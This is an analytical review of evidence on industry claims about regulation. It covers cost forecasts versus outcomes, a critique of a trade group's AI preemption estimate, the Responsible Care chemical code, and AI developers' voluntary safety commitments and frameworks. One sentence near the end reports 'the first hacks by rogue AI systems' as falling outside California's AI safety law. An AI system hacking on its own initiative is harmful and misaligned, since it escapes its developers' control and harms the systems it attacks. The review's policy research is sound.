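Tran and colleagues doubt that the industry can capture regulators through public comments alone, while Birhane and colleagues find capture in almost all the material they examined. Carvão and colleagues find disagreement within the industry, but Leach finds the same few beliefs repeated. Most of the conflict between these findings arises because the studies measured different things.

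Studies that measure different things could all be right about the same letter. Suppose an association sends an agency a ten-page letter that asks for one national AI law and cites thirty statutes. Tran and colleagues would count it as unusually well sourced, while Carvão and colleagues would record its position on state laws. If Reuters quoted the letter's complaint about conflicting rules, Birhane and colleagues would record an argument against regulation. Companies can also agree, as Leach found, that AI will bring great benefits and that the United States must lead, and still disagree about compulsory testing.

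None of these methods can detect what someone has left out. The chemical makers' association left the animal studies out of its 1973 reply about vinyl chloride, and even an accurate computer analysis of that reply could have missed the omission. These methods also miss private meetings, except those a reporter hears about.

How often an argument appears is also a poor measure of its effect. Complaints about inconsistent rules appeared in only 5% of the Reuters articles, but they were central to the campaign against state AI laws in the United States. The sample ended in March 2025, before Congress voted on whether to override those laws. Tran and colleagues could not test whether citations influenced agencies, because many of the requests they studied have not led to a rule.

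## Industry cost predictions compared with costs after regulation

Testing whether warnings about a rule's cost are right requires comparing an ex ante estimate, made before the rule applies, with an ex post estimate, made afterwards. Counting the warnings doesn't measure their accuracy. The forecasts about vinyl chloride did badly in such a comparison. Researchers have since checked forecasts for dozens of other rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, and the results are more mixed than that famous case suggests.

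### How to check a forecast

Cost estimates made before and after regulation are comparable only if they cover the same rule. Agencies often loosen a rule between the proposal and the final version, so a forecast for the stricter proposal will look too high even if it was right.

Predicted and actual costs are comparable only if they cover the same items. Agencies usually count equipment and running costs but leave out managers' time and the investments that companies abandon. In some economic models, the long-run cost to society is 30–50% higher than companies' direct spending. A critic who includes these wider effects and an agency that leaves them out can disagree without either having made a mistake.

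The baseline, or what would have happened without the rule, is the hardest part of the comparison because nobody can observe it, even afterwards. If a steelmaker was going to replace its old furnaces anyway, the rule did not cause that expense.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) uses an invented example to show how many ways a forecast can go wrong. In the example, an agency expects each of 100 plants to cut its daily emissions from 100 units to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The table gives this forecast and five possible outcomes.

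| | Plants | Emissions per plant | Cost per plant | Total cost | Units removed | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast** | 100 | 100 → 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | 7,500 | $2,667 |
| **Equipment is cheaper** | 100 | 100 → 25 | $100,000 | $10 million | 7,500 | $1,333 |
| **There are more plants** | 150 | 100 → 25 | $200,000 | $30 million | 11,250 | $2,667 |
| **Plants were already cleaner** | 100 | 50 → 25 | $200,000 | $20 million | 2,500 | $8,000 |
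| **Plants cut less than expected** | 100 | 100 → 50 | $200,000 | $20 million | 5,000 | $4,000 |
| **Several errors at once** | 200 | 50 → 25 | $100,000 | $20 million | 5,000 | $4,000 |

In the last row, the total cost matches the forecast, although the agency was wrong about the number of plants, their starting emissions and the cost per plant. Twice as many plants as expected each paid half as much, but together they removed a third less pollution than forecast, so each unit removed cost 50% more. Both sides would be telling the truth if an industry association complained about the cost per unit and an environmental group replied that each plant had paid half the forecast.

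### The agencies' record

Harrington and colleagues then examined 25 rules, most of them from the EPA or OSHA. They called a forecast accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's stated range or within 25% of the forecast. Twelve rules cost less in total than the agency had estimated, 2 cost more, 5 cost about what the agency expected, and the researchers could not tell for the other 6. The paper's summary gives 6 as the number of rules that cost more, but in the detailed results that number refers to the cost per unit of pollution removed. In 2000 they published a version with 28 rules, of which 14 cost less in total than forecast and 3 cost more.

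All of these forecasts came from regulators. The researchers left out industry's forecasts because companies have a motive to exaggerate, so the results cannot show whether industry does exaggerate.

The results also do not show that regulation usually delivers its planned benefits for less than predicted. The EPA and OSHA underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it. Harrington and colleagues note that total costs were often lower than estimated because a rule had removed less pollution than planned.

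Simpson (2011) argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that even a clear majority of overestimates would not prove that forecasters are biased. If most rules cost somewhat less than forecast and a few cost far more, a forecaster who is right on average will be too high most of the time. Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also make an unbiased forecaster look biased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, so that an unbiased forecast is $100 million. The forecast is 2 times the actual cost if the rule costs $50 million, and 0.67 times if it costs $150 million. The average of those ratios is 1.33, so the forecaster appears to overestimate by a third.

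Simpson, an economist at the EPA, fitted a line to the cost forecasts and later estimates for 18 rules from four countries. Unbiased forecasts would give a slope of 1, and the slope was 0.95, too close to 1 to show any bias. But individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later estimate to 11 times as much, so an official could not have relied on any one of them. The sample is also small and overrepresents the Netherlands, which keeps unusually good statistics.

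More recent work has found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs than the early reviews did. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarises 34 comparisons covering 24 regulations and reports a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. They regard the earlier conclusions as only suggestive, because the reviews relied on small, overlapping samples and often on rough measures of cost. They do not offer a new average, since few of the 28 studies measured a rule's total cost. They found that for nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected.

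### Industry's own forecasts

Far fewer researchers have checked industry's predictions. In 1980 the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment under five rules from the 1970s with what companies later reported. According to Simpson, industry had overestimated in four of the five cases and the EPA in three. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Harrington and colleagues doubt that the spending data were good enough for this comparison, because they did not separate spending on one rule from spending on another.

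Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges made a much stronger claim in a 1997 article for The American Prospect. They had found a dozen cases in which somebody had gone back to check, and the forecast had been too high in every one, usually by more than double. Some of these forecasts came from industry:

- Chemical companies predicted that controlling benzene would cost $350,000 per plant. They soon found substitutes that almost eliminated the cost.
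- In 1993 carmakers predicted that limits on CFCs, the coolants that damage the ozone layer, would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car. By 1997 the estimate was $40 to $400.

But most of the forecasts on Goodstein and Hodges's list came from agencies or their consultants, and some of the comparisons were between two forecasts. For example, the EPA's estimate for controlling air pollution from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, fell from $4 billion in 1987 to at most $400 million in 1991. Goodstein and Hodges treat this as an overestimate, though nobody had yet complied with the rule. Harrington and colleagues concluded that the estimate the EPA made when it issued the rule in 1993 was too low per unit of pollution.

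Goodstein and Hodges have better evidence on jobs. In 1990 the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author wrote a report for the Business Roundtable on proposed changes to the Clean Air Act. Their "rock-bottom" forecast was 20,000 job losses, mostly from coke oven closures. Congress passed the changes and set aside money to retrain displaced workers. Nearly seven years later, fewer than 7,000 people had received this help. Most were coal miners, and none came from closed coke plants. Some workers may have lost jobs without claiming aid, but a wave of closures is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

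Simpson mentions two other reviews that compared industry's forecasts with the outcome. One covered 17 American rules on fuels and vehicles and found that the EPA's forecasts were closer to the actual price changes than industry's. The other, from the Stockholm Environment Institute, found that industry's estimates during negotiations were consistently too high. The evidence that industry overestimates costs is therefore fairly consistent, but it is limited and does not support a standard discount that officials could apply to the next forecast.

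### Sulfur dioxide

The best-known example is the acid rain programme that Congress created in 1990. Power companies had to hold a permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and could buy, sell or save permits. Industry forecast costs as high as $1,500 a ton, and the EPA predicted $750. Permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999.

A permit price, however, depends on the cost of removing one more ton of pollution, excluding money companies have already spent, so it can differ from the average cost. Suppose a power company pays $10 million for a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust, and it removes 100,000 tons over its life. Running it costs another $100 a ton, which brings the average cost to $200 a ton. Once the company has built the scrubber, it will keep running it as long as permits sell for more than $100. If many companies are in this position, the permit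 price can settle far below their average cost.

Something like this seems to have happened. Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998), in *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, put the actual average cost in the programme's first phase at about $200 a ton, within the range of the original projections. They acknowledge that the Edison Electric Institute, the power companies' association, helped pay for the work. Harrington and colleagues, who drew partly on the same work, also judged that predictions of the first phase's total cost had been about right, because companies built so many scrubbers.

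Saved permits also lowered the price. Many companies cut emissions early, saved the spare permits and put off their most expensive investments. A permit was then worth roughly the money it would save its owner years later, minus the interest the owner could have earned in the meantime. *SO2 Allowance Trading* calculates that this delay alone brings the expected price close to what buyers paid.

The $1,500 forecast of permit prices was therefore far too high, but that does not mean cutting sulfur cost a tenth or a twentieth of what everyone had expected. Part of the saving also came from outside the programme. Railway deregulation made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from the western states, and this and other changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without it.

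### Why forecasts go wrong

People usually attribute cost overestimates to innovation, and there are good examples. Power companies found that scrubbers removed about 95% of the sulfur, not the 80–85% forecasters had assumed. They also learned to burn far more low-sulfur coal in old boilers than people had thought possible. In the 1970s officials expected a limit on the pesticide hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their methods and had to destroy only three.

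An alarming cost forecast may help to make itself wrong. If it delays a rule by several years, engineers have time to find a cheaper method, and the industry then appears to have exaggerated, even though its forecast might have been fairly accurate for immediate compliance.

Costs can also fall below forecasts because companies don't fully comply with a rule. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend $93 million on equipment to meet the agency's 1976 coke oven rule, plus $34 million a year. In 1977 they spent between $5 million and $7 million altogether. Goodstein and Hodges present this as another inflated forecast. Harrington and colleagues attribute much of the gap to incomplete compliance, and they think OSHA had underestimated the cost of each unit of protection. Some companies may have ignored the rule because it was so expensive.

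Agencies also soften rules after estimating their cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a study that found agencies made cost-saving changes while drafting all twelve rules it examined. In 1976 OSHA's consultant estimated that a proposed limit on cotton dust would cost $700 million a year. OSHA then allowed more dust in parts of the textile industry, and the estimate fell to $205 million. By 1982 a new study put the cost at $83 million. Goodstein and Hodges point out that the changes to the rule explain only some of the fall in estimated cost.

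The remaining explanation is deliberate exaggeration, which is hard to prove from numbers alone. A company's engineer who has a week to answer a survey will probably quote the price of equipment already on the market, because nobody will pay for a cleverer design until the rule is final. The resulting estimate is too high even though the engineer is honest. Agencies also overestimate costs, partly because they get much of their data from industry and partly because a high estimate is safer in court. Companies complain when an agency's estimate is too low but have no reason to correct one that is too high. The best sign of deliberate exaggeration is therefore an industry forecast that exceeds the agency's for the same rule. For sulfur dioxide, the EPA's forecast was far too high, and industry's highest forecast was double the EPA's.

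Companies sometimes gain by understating the cost of regulation. If a government plans to set a fee per ton of pollution based on companies' own estimates of cleanup costs, they benefit from giving low estimates. A firm may also play down the cost of a rule that it expects to hurt its rivals more.

### When costs were too low

Governments have often underestimated the cost of cleaning up existing pollution. In 1972 the EPA thought the country needed $12.6 billion of sewage treatment systems. Spending on sewage treatment over the next decade exceeded $160 billion, though that figure may include more than the systems the EPA had in mind. Cleanups of toxic waste sites in the federal Superfund programme ran 44% over budget on average. The agency and its contractors both benefit from a low estimate for a cleanup because it gets the project approved, whereas under an ordinary rule the companies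 that have to pay will object to a low estimate.

Regulation can also cost more than predicted when expected innovation does not happen. The EPA's renewable fuel standard required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel or buy credits from others. According to Morgenstern, credit prices in 2013 and 2014 exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. Speculation explains some of the difference, but average prices were also well above the estimate. The EPA had counted on advanced biofuels that companies were slow to develop, and prices fell only after the agency announced plans to reduce the required amounts.

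### CCIA's $600 billion

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, the association's chief economist, forecasts that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the government $39 billion on contracts and bring in $561 billion in extra tax between 2026 and 2035.

The contract savings rest on these assumptions:

- The government will spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, lawyers and other professional services over ten years.
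- Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, a figure from CCIA's own research.
- Preemption would raise the use of AI in these firms by 20%, which would make them 3% more productive.
- The firms would pass the whole saving on to the government.

The tax revenue rests on three others:

- AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. This comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and is the lowest of four forecasts that Wagener considered.
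- The Treasury will collect 17.3% of the extra output.
- None of the extra output would appear without preemption.

Wagener's calculation attributes the entire gain from AI to preemption, though he never states this assumption. He uses the official projection of output as the path without preemption, then adds all of that gain to get output with preemption. In the text, he claims only that "most" of the benefits would come after 2035 without preemption. For the contract savings, he assumes that preemption would increase the use of AI by only a fifth.

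The total can therefore be written as:

*saving = $39 billion + (share of AI's gain that depends on preemption × $561 billion)*

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of CCIA's method alone.

| Assumption | Contracts | Tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CCIA's own** | $39 billion | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| **Half of AI's gain depends on preemption** | $39 billion | $281 billion | $320 billion |
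| **A fifth depends on it** | $39 billion | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| **A twentieth depends on it** | $39 billion | $28 billion | $67 billion |
| **Use of AI by contractors' staff rises by 20%, from 50% to 60% of workers** | $20 billion | $561 billion | $581 billion |
| **AI adds 0.4 points a year to growth instead of 0.15** | $39 billion | $1,496 billion | $1,535 billion |

The contractors' row has little effect on the total, but it reveals an error. A 15% boost produces a 3% gain only if an additional 20% of all workers start using AI. If half of them already use it, a 20% increase in the number of users adds only 10% of the workforce.

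Wagener had used the higher growth rate six months earlier in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which put the total saving at up to $269 billion. That version added the same $120 billion to output every year instead of letting each year's gain build on the last. The November version let the gains accumulate, so its total was more than twice as large despite a much lower growth rate. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, confirms that growth affects deficit projections more than anything else, so an analyst can change the result substantially by choosing a different growth path.

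Penn Wharton expects AI as a whole to reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton, but warns that it is too early to be confident. CCIA therefore expects a larger budget gain from preemption alone than Penn Wharton, its source, expects from the entire technology. Timing is one likely reason, since Penn Wharton expects the boost to growth to peak in the early 2030s and CCIA spreads it evenly from 2026. The fixed tax share may be another. The Budget Lab at Yale also found that an AI boom would help the budget only to a limited extent under current taxes, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

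CCIA's estimate also has a baseline problem. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) raised its forecast of annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points in February 2026 because of AI and other investment. Over ten years that comes to about 1% of output, a large part of the 1.5% that CCIA credits to preemption. The CBO generally assumes that current law will continue, so it expects this gain with the state laws in place.

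Later data could test parts of the estimate. If productivity rises faster than CCIA's baseline while state AI laws remain in force, AI's gains do not all depend on preemption, though other events could also affect productivity. Researchers could also compare how quickly businesses adopt AI in states with strict laws and in similar states without them, before and after the laws apply. If companies design one product to satisfy the strictest state, a strict law might slow adoption everywhere, and researchers would need to account for this effect because the comparison would miss it. If Congress passes preemption, the prices that professional firms charge the government would show whether any savings reach taxpayers. Researchers will probably never be able to test the $561 billion figure directly, because nobody can isolate the tax revenue that one law caused.

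Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cited a study by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, which predicted that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under its AI law. This forecast cannot be checked against the law's actual effects, because Colorado replaced the law in May, before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

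## Whether industry safety codes changed members' conduct

The self-regulation frame, in which industry codes make binding rules unnecessary, depends on companies behaving better with a code than they would without one. Researchers can test this by comparing members of a trade association with similar companies outside it. They have done so most thoroughly for Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, because US law requires both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions.

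### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company's plant in West Virginia also had a leak soon afterwards. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near the plants, people made little distinction between companies, so one firm's accident hurt the whole industry.

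The chemical makers' association adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership the next year. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. It required companies to set up certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the demand for less waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

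Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash 2002) recounts that at first only a consultant knew how individual members were doing. From 1996 a committee of the association's board learned which companies were behind, and staff urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned because of this pressure, but the association said it had expelled nobody. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for it was that antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on each other. Members could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their procedures. About half had done so by July 2000, and each company decided who saw the team's report.

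The association announced compulsory outside certification in 2002. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the new system began in 2005 and that every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Independent auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. They certify that the company has a system for setting and pursuing safety and environmental goals, but they don't limit its emissions.

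### Pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Adding up pounds of emissions would have treated a deadly gas like a mild solvent, so they weighted each chemical by the size of spill that companies had to report to the EPA:

*weighted emissions = the sum, over all chemicals, of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds)*

The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for milder ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of the most toxic chemicals counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with the total they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

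Companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that estimate relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that the code had not improved members' performance, but more cautious about saying that it had worsened it.

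The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period. An association could truthfully cite that fall in support of its code, even if the code did nothing to cause it.

Because companies choose whether to join, simply comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction. The code may look effective if firms that already planned to cut pollution joined to get credit for it, or useless if struggling firms joined to learn from others or improve their image.

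Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this problem by using instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but have no other effect on the outcome. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Researchers can use many such cases to estimate how membership itself affects a plant's pollution.

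This method works only if events in New Jersey do not affect Louisiana plants in some other way. The code would look more effective than it was if Dow copied the cleaner technology at its other plants, and less effective if Dow moved dirty production to Louisiana. The method cannot be used for companies with a single plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other instruments, including whether a firm had belonged to the association before the code existed.

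Their published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals almost four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of its calculations and an increase of 7–9% in several others. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average, and King and Lenox had reached the same conclusion by a different method.

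### Accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) examined 2,963 plants over the same years, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had about 1.6 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.1 at other plants. But after correcting for companies' choice to join, the economists estimated that the code prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

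The estimate depends heavily on that correction, which implies that member plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 without the code, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. Members may well run more dangerous processes, but that is a large difference to infer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched member plants with non-member plants that had similar recorded characteristics, and found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger estimate was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and they found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

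The instrument for membership in Responsible Care was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that came under strict air-pollution rules. Joining required little extra from companies that already had to cut these emissions. But companies under heavy environmental regulation might also manage safety more carefully, which would exaggerate the code's benefit. The evidence that Responsible Care prevented accidents is therefore weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce pollution.

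Still, both results could be true. An explosion stops production, damages equipment and brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs, so preventing one saves a company money. Prevention may require little more than attentive managers who fix mistakes, and workers have an interest in helping. Responsible Care could encourage this, because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often means buying equipment or redesigning a process. Many of the emissions were legal, so a company that spent the money might get little in return. If this explanation is right, a code works best when it encourages companies to do things that are already in their financial interest.

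After the 2010 BP oil spill, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers copy Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that at the time nobody had tested whether it or any similar programme reduced accidents.

### What certification changed

Compulsory certification let researchers test whether outside checks helped. They compared the change at member plants after 2005 with the change at non-member plants, a method called difference-in-differences. If emissions fell by a fifth in both groups, for example, the estimated effect of certification would be zero.

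The 2019 version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic and colleagues) found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results count against the idea that adding an auditor was enough to fix the programme, though they do not rule out a small benefit.

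One possible reason for the disappointing result is that a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass the audit. The code may also have had less left to achieve, since government rules covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

Companies did benefit from membership in their dealings with the government. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of an inspection was no lower, but regulators seem to have treated membership as a sign of good conduct even though the evidence on pollution gave them little reason to.

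### Promises by AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, days after promising the White House that they would share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance and helps fund outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum has also described what a developer's safety framework should contain, but members face no fines for ignoring its guidance.

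Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well 16 companies had kept the eight commitments introduced in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

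A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company did nothing. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the result on model weights probably understates how much they do to protect them. The average also includes companies that make few models of their own, and some of the promises made little sense for them.

The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, but this doesn't show that the Forum improved their conduct. They were among the largest developers, most had signed early, and joining the Forum probably earned them points for sharing information. Wang and colleagues could measure whether companies did what they had promised. But all 16 companies had made the promises, so there was no comparison group, like the one researchers had for Responsible Care, to show whether they would have done the same without promising.

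Developers made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The twenty companies that eventually signed agreed to assess their models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable ones and publish safety frameworks. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published a framework by November 2025.

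A published safety framework may commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many of the companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits.

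Those are harsh standards for a young industry, and the score depends on the researchers' choice of criteria. But a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so the low marks do not just reflect impossible demands. The study measures written frameworks, and a company could do more or less than its framework requires.

### When frameworks became compulsory

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. According to the National Law Review, a violation can cost up to $1 million, but only the state's attorney general can sue. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that, even if outside evaluation isn't mandatory, the published record could help regulators if a company's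 claims later prove false.

The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute exposed a weakness in the law. Each company writes the framework it must obey, so it can benefit from unclear wording.

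Companies can also change their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments. Of the changes that strengthened, weakened, removed or moved an existing commitment, 75% weakened, removed or moved it. That share falls to just under half if the 173 commitments that companies added are also counted. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it replaced a threshold that mentioned a doubling of the pace of AI research with a vaguer one.

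Zhu also examined whether readers could learn of the changes from the company's own announcement or list of revisions. For 64% of material changes, readers could not tell from these which commitment had changed and in what direction. For 30%, the company did not mention even the general subject of the change. Companies were more likely to leave out weakenings than improvements.

The new law did not visibly improve this. By the stricter test, companies failed to identify 60% of changes in revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in those made afterwards. The increase means little because there were only three revisions in the first group and five in the second. Language models did much of the sorting, and no second person checked it independently, but when other models repeated part of the work, the main figures moved by only a few percentage points.

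California's AI safety law did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

### Outside checks and sanctions

Some industry codes have had stronger enforcement than Responsible Care. The American association of chemical distributors voted in 1998 to make members accept on-site audits by an outside firm. Nash reports that the association ended the membership of nine companies that refused, after removing three others in 1995. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept audits because the manufacturers that supplied them wanted proof of good practice.

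A federal regulator backed the nuclear industry's code. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up to improve safety, has twice given the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and the regulator ordered one shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful. But nearly every company in such an industry joins at about the same time, so researchers have no similar non-members to compare them with.

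| Programme | Outside check | Penalty | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible Care before 2005** | Optional | Mostly peer pressure | No fall in pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| **Responsible Care from 2005** | Compulsory audit of management systems | Loss of membership, in principle | No clear further effect on pollution or accidents |
| **Chemical distributors' code** | Compulsory on-site audit | Loss of membership, used at least 12 times | No comparison of results when Nash wrote |
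| **Nuclear industry's institute** | Federal regulator | Shutdown | A favourable case study, but no comparison group |
| **White House AI commitments** | None built in | None | Average score of 53% |
| **California's AI frameworks** | No compulsory outside evaluation | Fines of up to $1 million | Too early to judge |

This evidence weakly favours codes that let outsiders check results and punish failure. The nuclear case supports both features, but that industry also had few companies and little competition, which may explain its success. The studies of Responsible Care suggest that auditing procedures is not enough, but there is also evidence against that conclusion. Vidovic and colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care's certification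 followed the same model.

Evaluating AI developers as rigorously as researchers have evaluated the chemical industry would require data on results that can be compared across companies. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government already required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had signed the code. AI has no such register, and California's annual summaries of developers' incident reports, due to start in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, so outsiders will not be able to use them to compare companies.

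## Experiments on how people respond to interested sources

When nobody has the data to check a claim, people can still consider who is making it. If a carmakers' association and a university both say that an exhaust limit is unworkable, a voter might give the association's claim less weight. Toenshoff's experiment suggested that people punish companies for lobbying against climate policy. But most experiments have found little sign that people also discount the companies' arguments.

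### Arguments and labels

*How interest groups influence public opinion* (Dür, 2018) reports an early 2015 survey of 6,826 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States. A control group gave its opinion without reading an argument, while everyone else first read one argument for or against the deal. The weak arguments were vague, for example that the deal would benefit the economy. The strong argument in favour was that it would create 150,000 jobs, and the strong argument against it concerned special protection for foreign investors. Some versions attributed the argument to unnamed supporters or opponents, and others to business associations, the country's main business association, Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth.

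The arguments influenced opinion much more than the names of their sources did. Dür estimated that a French respondent who read no argument had a 40% chance of favouring the deal. The strong argument in favour raised this to 46%, and the strong argument against lowered it to 19%. Naming a source made no significant difference, even to the weak arguments. People who deeply distrusted their national business association became only slightly less favourable when they saw its name. The strong arguments most influenced people who knew little about the deal.

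However, Dür gave respondents only the business association's name, not what it stood to gain. The experiment therefore tested whether people react to a label, which is not quite the same as reacting to a known interest. Some readers may also have skimmed past the label. Of those who read the weak argument from their national business association, 45% later said that the association strongly supported the deal, compared with 31% of the control group.

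In 2016 Dür asked about 4,000 people in Germany and Spain for their views on the Paris climate agreement. About 3,000 of them first read that Friends of the Earth, large companies or the country's main business association supported or opposed it, with no reasons given. The rest read nothing about any organisation. Only reading that Friends of the Earth opposed the agreement made much difference, and it lowered support. Opposition from an environmental group was surprising enough to make people reconsider. By the same reasoning, a trade association might be more persuasive when it asks for strict rules on its own members, though Dür did not test this.

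Many people may not know enough about associations to discount what they say. In Dür's survey, 28% of British respondents could not say how much they trusted the Confederation of British Industry, the country's main business association. *A Source Like Any Other?* (Jungherr, Wuttke and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 700 people in which many could not judge interest groups' credibility. It also reports a separate experiment with 8,245 people, in which a political party's message worked better on people who considered the party credible, but credibility made no such difference for interest groups.

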